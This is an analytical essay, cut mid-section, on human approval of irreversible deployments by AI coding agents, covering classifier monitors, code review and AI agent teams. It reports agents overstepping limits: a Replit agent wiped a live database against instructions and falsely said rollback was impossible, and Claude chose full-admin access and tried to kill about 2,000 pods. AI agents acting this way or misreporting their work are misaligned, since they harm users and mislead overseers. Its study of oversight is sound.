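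A company that is liable to its customers for a deployment does not escape that liability by recording that an employee approved it. The record may even help the customers by showing that the company had a chance to stop the deployment. AB 316 does not make approvers liable either. It covers anyone who "used" an AI, so a developer who was sued personally also could not argue in defense that the agent had acted autonomously, but the claimant would still have to prove the rest of the case. It is less clear that a colleague who only reviewed the agent's work "used" the agent.

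Some people carry personal legal risk. Freelancers who deploy their own work have no employer to pay for them, and an employee who falsifies an approval or hides a breach may commit an offence. Regulated industries can also attach duties to a named position. After the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018 and many lost access to their accounts, regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority also fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to ensure that the bank properly managed the supplier responsible for the work. The colleague who approved the `tax_ref` change had neither the formal regulatory duties nor the authority over the project that Abarca had as a senior executive.

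## Do human approvers catch the mistakes that agents make?

An approver can stop a harmful change only by noticing that it is harmful. The most detailed figures on how often people notice come from Anthropic, which published them in August 2026 when it made auto mode the default for many Claude Code users. In auto mode, a classifier model sorts actions into safe and dangerous, replacing most permission prompts.

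### One dangerous command among the routine ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers hired through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They did coding work with the agent in an environment built only for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

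Testers refused the command 143 times, or in 13.6% of sessions. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers refused six that it had allowed. The rest of the comparison follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

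The commands that got past the classifier tended to get past the testers too. Testers refused about 5% of them, compared with about 15% of the commands the classifier blocked. Requiring both to approve every command would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. Whether stopping those six justifies the interruptions depends on how much damage each could do.

The testers' refusal rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Habit probably explains some of the fall, but perhaps not all of it, because the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

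### What the testers had at stake

Anthropic was defending its decision to remove prompts from its product, and the study's results support that decision. The company describes the planted commands only as clearly dangerous. If they came from categories its classifier already checks for, such as mass deletion, the 89% figure overstates how well the classifier would do on less obvious commands.

A bigger problem is that the testers had nothing to lose. They did not own the code and were working in a throwaway environment, so a tester who recognised the danger could reasonably have approved the command anyway. The vendor recorded only the decision, so nobody can separate the testers who missed the danger from those who saw it and didn't care. An engineer whose own database was at risk would probably refuse more often. On the other hand, people are usually more careful when they know they are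 being evaluated, and these testers still approved 86% of the commands.

The experiment also didn't measure how many safe commands each side blocked. A fair comparison needs that number, because someone who refused everything would have scored 100%. In an earlier test, described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 actions from employees' everyday work, which suggests that it did not get its score by refusing everything.

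Outside the study, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are safe and should be approved, so that rate alone is weak evidence. Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are better evidence. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point turned the prompts off or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts off.

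Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June, in which users did have something at stake. It had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action that the user had not explicitly asked for and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and those who kept the prompts may have been doing riskier work, which weakens the comparison. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, which are presumably much worse than ordinary ones.

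Approving a deployment differs from all of this in two ways. The approver makes one decision instead of fifty and knows that it matters, so they should pay closer attention. But the danger may be harder to see. A dangerous command can be visible in a single line, whereas the danger in the `tax_ref` migration lay in a repository that the pull request did not mention.

### Careful about code, casual about commands

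Developers who review code carefully can still approve an agent's actions without looking closely. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, a study led from North Carolina State University, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. They asked how often respondents approved each of seven types of action without close review, including running destructive commands and changing databases or production settings. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers.

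The gap is too small to show whether care with code carries over to commands. With groups of this size, the true odds for careful reviewers could be less than half those of the others, or somewhat higher. The 61% is also less alarming than it sounds, because it includes every developer who was casual about at least one of seven types of action. For each type, 21% to 36% of respondents often approved without close review, and the figure was lowest for reading passwords and other secrets. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that approving a familiar, harmless action quickly can be sensible.

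These are also self-reports, and people may be reluctant to admit carelessness or unable to remember it. Anthropic's figures are based on what people did, but the people in the experiment had no stake in the result. The two studies have different weaknesses, but both found that many approvals involve little scrutiny, so this general finding is more believable than either percentage.

Developers who inspected diffs, which show the lines a change adds and removes, less often approved destructive commands or changes to production settings without careful review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. But careful people may simply be more likely to inspect diffs and to review risky actions closely.

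Awareness of the risks was not associated with more careful review. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. Heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more unexamined approvals than other developers for six of the seven types of action. A survey taken at one moment cannot show why these differences exist, but this one gives little support to the idea that warning staff about accidents improves approvals.

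### What code reviewers find

Research on code review long predates coding agents. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, by Bacchelli and Bird, reports that developers and managers at Microsoft gave finding defects as their main reason for reviewing code. But when the researchers classified hundreds of review comments, fewer concerned defects than expected. Reviews did more to spread knowledge of the code and keep people aware of each other's work.

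*Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015) reports that in Microsoft's engineering data, about 15% of review comments pointed to a possible defect, and at least half were about how easy the code would be to maintain.

Their title claims more than their evidence supports. As Entropic Thoughts' *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* points out, the share of comments about defects doesn't measure the share of defects that reviewers catch. Suppose a change contains one serious bug and a reviewer leaves seven comments, one of which identifies it. Only 14% of the comments concern a defect, but the reviewer caught 100% of the defects. To measure detection, researchers need to know which bugs the code contained, as Anthropic knew which commands were dangerous.

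Czerwonka and colleagues found that review comments were more useful when the reviewer knew the code. When reviewers had never worked with a part of the code before, the developers whose changes were under review found a third of the comments useful. By a reviewer's third time with the same code, the figure was about two thirds. Comments became less useful when a review covered 20 or more files. These ratings don't measure how many bugs reviewers caught, but both results support choosing a reviewer who knows the system and keeping the change small. The `tax_ref` change was as small as a change can be. The colleague may have known the main repository well, but needed to know the reporting code instead.

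Agent-written code seems to make the reviewer's job harder. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 51% of developers found it difficult to spot problems in code that looked plausible, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with what agents produce. To save the time a rewrite would cost, half sometimes accepted an agent's work with only a partial grasp of it, and 46% feared having to answer for code that they only partly understood or that no longer felt like their own. Someone who approves code without fully understanding it could face consequences for it but could not explain it, and accountability requires both.

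### The case for ending mandatory review

If reviewers catch so little, companies might do better to stop requiring them. In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026), a software researcher at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, argues that agents should replace mandatory human review for most changes. He uses the Microsoft studies to describe the purposes and limits of review, and tests of coding agents to support having agents do it instead.

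He says review is meant to find defects, enforce a consistent style, pass on knowledge and keep a team aware of changes, and he argues that agents can do all of this faster and more cheaply. An agent can read the full files, the tests and the history of the code together, while a person usually reads a diff. It can also write a fix and test it instead of only leaving a comment.

He then argues that companies cannot stay with the arrangement many now have, in which agents write code and people must approve it. An agent can produce hundreds of lines that look right but contain subtle errors that are hard for a person to spot by reading on a screen. Approval then becomes a formality, because the code looks correct and the tests pass. Agents also produce changes faster than people can read them, so either the queue grows or reviewers spend less time on each change.

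His last argument is that review keeps taking the same amount of time while agents leave fewer and fewer defects for people to find. Citing a 2018 study of code review at Google, he estimates that reviewing takes 10–15% of developers' working hours in large organisations.

Monperrus presents no new data, and his evidence is uneven. To support his claim that people rubber-stamp agent-written code, he cites the 2015 Microsoft paper, which predates coding agents by years. Anthropic's experiment and the survey of developers support the claim better. His case for agents relies on SWE-bench, a benchmark in which an agent repairs reported bugs in open-source projects and succeeds if the tests pass. Writing a patch that passes the tests is a different skill from noticing that a patch is dangerous even though it passes every test, as the `tax_ref` migration did.

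Monperrus also keeps more human approval than his title suggests. People would still decide on high-risk changes, new kinds of architecture and regulated code "where a named human must bear legal accountability". A deployment that cannot be undone is surely a high-risk change, so his position allows for a named approver there. He objects to requiring a person for everything else.

Monperrus would have a person review a change when the reviewing agents report uncertainty or the change crosses a set risk threshold. The agent that removed `tax_ref` was not uncertain, and a reviewing agent that repeated its search would not have been either. A threshold would have worked better if it depended on the type of change and not on an agent's estimate of the danger. A rule that treats every deleted column as high-risk, for example, can be applied without judging whether the column is in use.

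### Can another model do the checking?

Monperrus warns that a model reviewing code may approve a change without comment when it is unsure, whereas an unsure colleague will usually say so. A model that reviews code written by its own model family may also miss the errors that family tends to make. An attacker can hide instructions in a change to influence the model reviewing it. His remedies include requiring several different models to agree and training them to say when they don't know.

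Anthropic reports that an early version of its classifier let through 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that the company examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, a user who said "clean up the PR" had not agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. The sample is small, but the cases came from real work, and the 83% that the classifier caught is not far from the 89% in the later experiment.

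The classifier would probably have allowed the `tax_ref` deletion. Anthropic gives it only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, so that the agent's arguments cannot influence its decision. Its input would have shown a developer asking to remove a column and an agent removing that column. The developer had consented to the deletion, but the belief that nothing used the column was wrong, and a check for consent does not test that belief.

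If the company gave a reviewing agent access to both repositories, the agent could find the tax report in seconds, while the human colleague had no reason to look for it. An agent with access to only the main repository would repeat the original mistake. For this kind of error, what the reviewer can see matters more than whether the reviewer is a person.

Anthropic called the early version of its classifier "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". In August, with much better results, it still recommended that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes production changes. A seller's admission that its product has limits usually deserves some trust, though this one also suits Anthropic, whose terms limit its liability. The advice assumes that careful review works better than the habitual review that the testers mostly practised, which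 is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

### Do release approvals reduce failures?

Some companies require another approval shortly before release, from a senior manager or from a change advisory board, a committee that decides whether significant changes may go ahead. DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud, surveys people who build and run software. Its *State of DevOps 2019*, published before coding agents existed, found no evidence that a more formal approval process was associated with a lower change fail rate, the share of changes that cause a failure in production.

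Respondents whose organisations required such approval were also 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. DORA's measure of performance includes speed, and waiting for a committee is slow, so this figure is weaker evidence against approval than it seems. The result for failures is more surprising. DORA's explanation is that extra approvals delay releases, so teams save up changes and release them in larger batches, which are more likely to break something. DORA reports that its survey data supported this.

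A survey cannot rule out reverse causation. Companies with fragile systems or a history of bad releases have more reason to set up an approval board, and their higher failure rates could hide any benefit from the board. The change fail rate is also a poor test of approval for irreversible changes because it counts a brief outage and a destroyed database as one failure each, so a board that prevented one disaster in five years would barely change the rate.

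Change boards may also reject very little. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes a review of financial firms in which boards approved over 90% of the major changes they considered, and some rejected none in 2019. As with permission prompts, a high approval rate doesn't necessarily mean poor review, since staff may fix or withdraw weak proposals before the meeting. But if a board has rejected nothing all year, its record doesn't prove that it would stop a bad change.

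DORA still recommends human approval. Its current guidance, *Streamlining change approval*, calls for review by a colleague during development, together with automated tests. This satisfies separation of duties, the rule that the person who makes a change may not be the only one who approves it. The guidance warns that board members far removed from a change may not understand its implications, which fits the Microsoft finding about familiarity. It also advises teams to give high-risk changes extra scrutiny, because people who must treat every change alike cannot concentrate on the few that need it.

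DORA's newer research covers AI but does not repeat the test of formal approval. Google Cloud (2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 people and reported that greater use of AI was still associated with less stable software delivery. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, says that teams using AI deliver more changes, but often with less stability where their foundations are weak. DORA attributes the instability to a larger volume of changes than testing and other controls can handle.

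The survey closed in July 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since. A later DORA report, from May 2026, covers the financial return on AI. According to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), the report warns that AI magnifies existing problems in organisations without mature platforms, clear workflows and strong reviews.

More recent data from CircleCI, which sells automated software building and testing, suggest that part of the problem is easing. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026), an article in the company's newsletter, draws on more than 22 million automated workflows from August. The success rate on main branches had recovered from a five-year low, but most teams were not delivering any faster, because reviewing and integrating changes had not become much easier. A successful workflow shows that a change passed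 the automated checks, not that it worked in production, so these data don't establish whether the instability DORA found has gone.

### Which approval could have saved the tax references?

A permission prompt would have done almost nothing, because the developer would have been approving a deletion they had already requested. The evidence against prompts for single commands is stronger than for any other kind of approval, at least when an agent issues dozens of commands in a session. For routine commands, a classifier and tight limits on access are better protection, and a click on "allow" is poor evidence that anyone considered the consequences.

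**Code review** was slightly more likely to catch the mistake, because a colleague who knew about the quarterly report might have remembered it on seeing the column's name. The evidence supports keeping human review where the reviewer knows the affected system and the change is small enough to read. It gives much less support to requiring a review from whoever is free. An agent that can search every repository would be a better check on whether code is in use.

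With **plan review**, the agent would have described its plan before acting, perhaps as "search the main repository for uses of `tax_ref`, then remove the column". A developer who knew about the other repository could have spotted the gap more easily in that plan than in the finished migration, and told the agent to search that repository too.

Users seem to engage with plans, since they reject 39% of those that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of permission prompts. The 39% is not a detection rate, because many of those rejections probably reflect a change of mind or a preference for another design, and Anthropic did not test whether people caught dangerous steps planted in plans. Plan review is still promising, because developers in the survey most often stepped in when an agent had misunderstood the task (65%) or chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), and a plan can reveal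 both mistakes. Only 34% stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky command.

The release decision was the last chance to keep the data. A board reviewing a list of changes would probably have approved this one, since most boards approve most changes. Someone responsible for the customer database could have asked which other programs read it and held the release until they had an answer. DORA's results are evidence against sending every significant change to outsiders for approval, but they don't cover a rule that sends only irreversible changes to one person who knows the system.

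## Why keep a named approver for irreversible deployments?

A person who knew the customer database might have held the `tax_ref` release, but no company can have such a person study every change. A company has to choose which deployments get that review, based on how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it.

### Degrees of irreversibility

A change is irreversible if nobody can restore the earlier state within an acceptable cost and time. Both vary, so irreversibility is a matter of degree.

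| What went wrong | What recovery involves | What may stay lost |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty code that left stored data alone | Redeploying the previous version, often within minutes | Sales or work lost during the fault |
| A bad change to a database's structure that kept the data | Writing and testing a second migration, perhaps over several days | Staff time, and the use of some features meanwhile |
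| Deleted data with no tested backup | Searching for other copies, or asking customers for the data again | Anything that nobody else kept |
| A leaked secret, such as a password or token | Replacing the secret and finding out who used it | Control over whatever an outsider copied |
| A message sent to the wrong people | Sending a correction | Control over what the recipients now know |

A rollback, which redeploys the previous version of the code, fully repairs only the first kind of damage. Version control keeps every earlier version of the code, but a database normally holds only its current contents. After the migration drops `tax_ref`, a rollback brings back code that expects the column, but not the values in it. Those have to come from a copy made before the deployment. Restoring the whole copy would erase everything customers and staff had entered since, so engineers would have to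 extract the one column and match each value to the right customer.

A change can also become harder to reverse over time. Suppose the company keeps its backups for 30 days. On 7 October, the day after the deployment, an engineer could have recovered the column in an afternoon. By early November, two months before the tax report failed, the last backup containing the column would have expired.

Backups also have to work. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA)'s *Trust Services Criteria* (2020), used for auditing service companies, includes periodic tests of whether backups are complete and intact. A company that has never restored from its backups doesn't know whether a deletion is reversible.

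The agent may not know whether an action can be reversed either. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides, describes an agent on the Replit platform that erased a live database in July 2025 while building software for SaaStr, a community for software businesses. The user had repeatedly told it to freeze the code. Records of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies disappeared. The agent reported that a rollback was impossible, but a restore worked. An agent that wrongly reported that a permanent deletion was recoverable would do more damage.

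The slides sort an agent's actions into five tiers, each with a default control:

- **Reading** files or logs is automatic.
- **Local, reversible** work, such as editing a private copy of the code, is also automatic.
- **Shared, reversible** work, such as opening a draft pull request, requires a notification.
- **External, consequential** actions, such as sending email or deploying, require a person to approve the exact effect.
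- **Irreversible or destructive** actions, such as deleting data, require two people or a "break-glass" procedure, an emergency route around the normal rule.

Sorting actions by type gives sensible defaults, but it can mislead about how reversible an action is. Sending email is one tier below deleting data, although nobody can unsend an email and a company with a good backup can restore the data. All deployments share a tier, although some take minutes to undo and others are permanent.

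Severity and reversibility are separate. A typo in a message to one customer can't be undone but does little harm, while Amazon lost millions of orders in its March outage even though it could reverse the fault that caused it. Anthropic combined the two when it graded harm in real sessions on a scale from 0, for a fully reversible action in the user's own workspace, to 10, for irreversible, company-wide harm such as leaking all of a company's source code. A combined scale works for comparing sessions, but a company deciding where to put an approver should judge severity and reversibility separately, and use the approver for changes that are both hard to undo and seriously harmful if they go wrong.

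### What is a hurried approver worth?

An invented example shows how much the size of the loss matters. Suppose that one change in 2,000 is harmful and that each approval costs $50 of somebody's time. On average, an approval saves

$$\text{saving per change} = p \times L \times d$$

where *p* is the share of changes that are harmful, *L* is the loss from a harmful change, and *d* is the share of harmful changes that the approver catches. The approval pays for itself if the saving exceeds $50. For *d*, the example borrows the 13.6% of dangerous commands that paid testers refused in Anthropic's experiment.

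| Situation | Expected loss per change before approval | Share the approver catches | Saving per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible loss of $5,000 | $2.50 | 13.6% | $0.34 |
| Irreversible loss of $4 million | $2,000 | 13.6% | $272 |
| Irreversible loss of $4 million, after an automated check | $220 | 5% | About $11 |

Approval costs more than it saves for the reversible loss, since even a perfect reviewer would save only $2.50 per change. But a reviewer who misses most problems still saves more than five times the cost of the approval when the loss is irreversible.

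But a company can run an automated check first. Anthropic's classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands, which leaves an expected loss of about $220 per change. The testers' six extra catches in 1,053 are worth about $11. To break even, the person would have to catch about 23% of what the check misses, but testers caught only 5%. On these figures, the mistakes that hurried reviewers catch do not justify the approval gate.

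The result depends heavily on the invented numbers. At the testers' catch rate, the approval would break even if the loss were about $17.5 million, or if about one change in 450 were harmful. A company that asks for approval only when a deployment deletes something might well exceed that rate. A company that could not survive a $4 million loss should be willing to pay more than the average saving to avoid it, as people do when they buy insurance. But the $50 leaves out the costs of waiting for an approver and refusing safe changes.

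The catch rates also come from a different task, in which testers judged single commands with nothing at stake. Catching 23% of the remaining mistakes seems achievable for someone who knows the database and makes two or three such decisions a week. Anthropic's experiment did not include anyone like that, so a company that relies on this expectation should test it by planting harmful changes of its own.

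### Accepting a loss on other people's behalf

Some deployments require a judgment even when nobody has made a mistake. Suppose the agent had found the tax report, and the company still wanted to delete the column because storing tax references is a privacy risk. Somebody would have to decide whether the report was worth more than the reduction in risk, and more testing would not settle that. The company can give a manager the authority to decide, and the record then shows that the company chose to accept the loss of the report.

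A company can delegate this authority to software, as Cursor's customers do when they set a risk threshold below which its agent may approve changes. A person has then accepted the losses in advance and in general terms. That is good enough for small losses, but the person would be accepting a large one without knowing what it was. The UT Austin slides recommend that an approval cover one exact effect and "never a goal". They treat it as a common misunderstanding that approving a goal also approves any reasonable way of reaching it. The developer in the example agreed to remove an unused column, which is a different decision from deleting one the company needed.

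Another fair objection is that the customers never gave the manager authority over their data. Naming an approver does not solve this problem, which affects most business decisions. It helps only if the company chooses someone whose job includes protecting the data and who will not be penalized for delaying the release.

### What a person might notice that a model would not

The two engineers at Bashi AI both told Manji that their reviews had made a difference when they tested a change against something outside the diff. One had run a test on an agent-built change five times and seen it fail three times, although the platform's automated run had passed. The engineer called that pass "green by luck". The other mentioned boundary values, the extreme inputs at which code often breaks.

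Two people's answers to their own manager are weak evidence. These checks also don't need a person, since an agent can run a test five times or try extreme inputs. Knowledge is no longer a reason to involve a human once a company writes it down or connects the agent to the system that holds it. Monperrus, who wants to end mandatory code review, would still have people oversee changes that depend on requirements no agent has been given. There should be fewer of these changes as companies connect more systems to agents, but there will probably always be some, because some facts exist only in people's heads, such as a promise a salesperson made to a customer by phone.

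People might also catch errors that the writing and checking models share, though Anthropic's results offer little support for this. Most of the commands that got past its classifier also got past the testers. Manji points out that a person who checks an agent's findings may also miss what the agent missed. An approver who begins with the agent's summary is therefore less independent than one who begins by asking the owner of the reporting code. A model from a different developer would be a cheaper second opinion, provided it could search every repository.

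A related argument is that agents' abilities are uneven, so an agent that does difficult work well may still make a serious mistake on something simple. Anthropic describes two cases from its own offices. When someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, it chose a role with full administrative control. In a long session, it tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of processors. Most engineers would have recognised either action as wildly out of proportion. But the classifier stopped both, so these cases support having some check on agents more than they support requiring a human to do the checking.

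Uneven ability matters more for rare changes. A company can measure how well its automated check handles routine changes because it has thousands of examples. But it may delete a column from a central database only a few times a year, so it has little basis for assuming the check will handle those deletions as well.

Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions personally for high-stakes production changes, even though its classifier targets irreversible and destructive actions. The classifier should also never approve sending code or secrets outside the organisation, which is irreversible, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

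### What auditors ask for

Companies that sell software to other businesses often need a SOC 2 report, in which an independent auditor assesses their controls against the AICPA's criteria. Under CC8.1, the criterion for changes, a company "authorizes, designs, develops or acquires, configures, documents, tests, approves, and implements changes" to its infrastructure, data, software and procedures (quoted in Kirkpatrick, 2019, *SOC 2 Academy*). The AICPA's accompanying notes, called points of focus, include a process for approving changes before they take effect.

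The AICPA revised those notes in 2022. Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* summarizes the revision and stresses separation of duties, so that nobody can approve or test their own work. An agent that writes a migration and then approves it would clearly break that rule. It is less clear whether a second agent could be the approver, because CC8.1 does not mention people. Manji, whose company is preparing for a SOC 2 audit, says the criterion does not prescribe review by two people. Approval from a second account was the evidence Bashi AI chose to offer.

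The AICPA has proposed a revision of the SOC 2 criteria and is taking comments until 15 January 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026). The accounting firm KPMG expects the new criteria to cover emerging technologies such as AI. COSO, whose framework many companies use for their financial controls, has already published guidance on generative AI. It recommends matching the amount of human review, approval and separation of duties to the risk of each use, according to Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI*. A company could cite that guidance to keep a human approver for irreversible deployments and drop the requirement for small ones.

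Passing an audit is a good commercial reason to keep a named approver, because customers may refuse to buy without an audit report. It is a poor safety reason, because an auditor mostly sees that an approval exists, and the record doesn't show whether the approver was careful.

### Someone to question in January

The session that wrote the migration is gone by the January review, and a new one can only infer its reasons. A named approver can still be there. The developer can explain why they wanted the column removed, and the approver can explain why the company accepted the risk of permanently losing the data. Even a weak answer would help. If the approver says, "I assumed we had a backup," the reviewers know to check how long the company keeps its backups and who knows about that limit.

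Expecting to be questioned afterward could plausibly also make an approver more careful. Anthropic's experiment provides no evidence either way, because the testers had no reason to expect questions about a lost database.

A named approver can become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for a failure they had little control over. An approver who saw only that the automated checks had passed, and had no realistic chance to refuse, can later say only that the checks passed. If a company can't give the approver the relevant facts and the power to stop the release, it should record that it relied on automated checks and have a senior manager answer for that policy.

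### Why one name instead of a group?

A whole team asked to approve a risky deployment might not notice more problems than a single approver would, because each person tends to do less when others could act. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. tianpan.co's *The AI Bystander Effect* (2026) recounts an experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané in which participants heard someone having a seizure. Of those who thought they were alone with the victim, 85% intervened, compared with 31% of those who believed four other people could also hear.

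Strangers in a sudden emergency can each assume that someone else will help. Engineers may have time to read a change, but when a deployment request is posted to a channel with five members, each can still assume that one of the others is reading it.

#### Teams of AI agents

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found similar behaviour among AI agents. It followed up *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues), which found that agents trained to behave well individually can still behave badly as a group.

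In the main experiment, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of spending at most $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose what to give up. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the safety goal meant treating at least 27 people, which brought the average cost to at least $1,445.

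Srinivasan and colleagues compared one agent working alone with a team of a project manager and eight coders, who each wrote one part of a program. All nine team members ran on the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's did. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and five points or less with two of the less capable models.

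The team's agents less often ran the finished program on the synthetic patient data they had been given, so they less often discovered that the program was missing cases. Agents that did discover this sometimes left the problem alone because it was outside their part of the work. The accounting firm KPMG warns that in financial reporting, too, an agent may rely on another agent's flawed output because checking it is not part of its task.

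The researchers then tried to close the gap. In one version, the project manager made one coder the safety lead, with responsibility for the whole system and permission to change any file. In another, the manager wrote a document of the system's safety requirements. The table gives the average improvement over an ordinary team across five models, and how much of that improvement disappears after accounting for whether any agent tested the program, discovered the harm and tried to fix it.

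| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught, in percentage points | Share that testing, discovery and fixing explain |
|---|---|---|
| One agent working alone | 24 | 84% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15 | 6% |
| Team with both | 32 | 62% |
| Team with a group chat | 13 (not statistically significant) | 74% |

The safety lead seems to have worked by getting someone to test the whole program and act on the result, and the document by making each coder more cautious. The lead alone had uneven results on two of the five models, so it was less dependable than the averages suggest. Only the lead and the document together reliably matched a single agent.

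The arrangements that failed are just as relevant to human approval. Telling all eight coders that each was personally responsible for safety did not close the gap. Requiring them to report concerns to the manager did not either, presumably because someone had to notice a concern first. Review by dedicated reviewers, other coders or the manager also failed, even when reviewers were instructed to look for safety problems.

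This is a problem for the usual approval gate, because a named approver is much more like a manager who reviews each piece of work before accepting it than like the safety lead, who could test the whole system and repair any part of it. The experiment therefore supports making one person responsible for the result and giving them the means to investigate more than it supports asking one person to approve what others submit. In the column example, a database owner who had to find every program that read the column before releasing the change would be like the safety lead, while a colleague who only reads the pull request would be like the reviewers.

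There are other reasons for caution. The agents were all Claude models, and agents that stay within their assigned tasks may do so because of their training, while people have other motives. The study also measured how agents traded safety against cost, whereas the `tax_ref` deletion was a plain mistake. In a second task, agents built a news recommender and had to choose between views and avoiding misinformation. The team did worse than the single agent by 12 to 17 points with four of the models, but by only three points with Mythos Preview, which had the largest gap on the sepsis task. The safety lead helped inconsistently on the news task, and diffusion of responsibility explained the gap less well. On ten consulting assignments, some ethically dubious, an independent ethics lead raised an Opus 4.1 team's ethics score above the single agent's.

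Naming one approver doesn't rule out having a second person check the change. UT Austin's slides call for two people to authorise destructive actions, and this can work if each answers a separate question. One might confirm that no other program uses the column, while the other decides whether the company can accept losing it. If both are asked only whether the change looks all right, each has a reason to rely on the other.

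### The case for spending the money elsewhere

Waiting for an approver can also cause harm. At Bashi AI, the median time from opening a pull request to merging it rose from one hour to almost 22 after the approval rule took effect, though Manji warns that other changes in the same weeks also affected it. If a fault costs a company $10,000 an hour and the approver is asleep for three hours, the delay costs $30,000, or 600 times the price of the approval. Delay also causes harm when attackers are exploiting a security hole that the company already knows how to close.

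Most urgent fixes would not need this kind of approver, because rolling back faulty code or switching off a feature is reversible. But some actions are both urgent and irreversible, such as cancelling a stolen master key that hundreds of programs still use. The AICPA's notes provide for a separate emergency process. The UT Austin slides would require stronger proof of identity, detailed logs and a review afterwards for the emergency route. They also warn against treating an approver's absence as permission.

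When a team uses an emergency route, approval may come late or never. In late September and early October, mostly during an emergency security fix, Bashi AI's team made 17 merges into its protected branches without prior approval. Thirteen received approval afterwards and four never did. Late approval may satisfy an auditor, but it cannot restore deleted data. A company should therefore reserve the emergency route for cases where waiting would probably do more damage than a wrong decision.

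The strongest argument against the approver is that the same money could prevent more loss elsewhere. In the invented example, 2,000 approvals cost $100,000, but only one of the changes is harmful, and a hurried reviewer will probably miss it. Suppose the company instead spent the money on tested backups and delayed deletion, which turned a $4 million irreversible loss into a $5,000 reversible one. With the automated check already in place, that would save about $220 per change, roughly 19 times what the hurried approver saves. Backups and delayed deletion would also protect against mistakes that nobody recognised beforehand, and against an agent that reached production without going through the approval gate, as happened at PocketOS.

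This argument is right about most deployments, and a company that hasn't tested its backups should do so before it appoints approvers. But some effects cannot be undone, such as leaking a secret or sending a message that people have already read. Others are meant to be permanent. If a customer exercises a legal right to have their data erased, keeping a spare copy in case of error defeats the purpose. Someone also has to decide whether a change is reversible, and the Replit agent's false report shows why a company should not leave that decision to the agent alone.

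The company could have split the `tax_ref` change into two deployments. The first would rename the column without deleting its data, and would need no special approval because anyone could change the name back. The tax report would then have failed in January with the data intact, so an engineer could have repaired it that morning. Only the second deployment, which would delete the column after at least one full quarter without complaints, would need a named approver.

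## When does a named approval stop showing that a person decided?

Suppose the company names the owner of the customer database as approver for the deployment that finally deletes `tax_ref`. Afterwards the release record contains her name, the revision and the time. It looks the same whether she studied the change and accepted the loss, approved it in two minutes without being able to tell what it would do, or was in a meeting while an agent approved it through her account.

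### Authority without capacity

In *The Responsibility Vacuum*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) describe what happens when people have to approve more than they can understand. They distinguish authority from capacity. Someone has authority over a decision if they have the formal right to trigger it, its effects are irreversible or bind others, and the organisation recognises them as the decision-maker. They can have authority without understanding the decision. Someone has capacity if, in the time available, they can understand what the decision does and how it could fail well enough to justify holding them responsible. Capacity depends on time, attention and access to the code and its background, so even an expert can lack it.

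A responsibility vacuum exists for a decision $D$ when it took effect but nobody had both:

$$\text{Vacuum}(D) \iff \text{Occurred}(D) \land \forall E:\ \neg\big(\text{Authority}(E,D) \land \text{Capacity}(E,D)\big)$$

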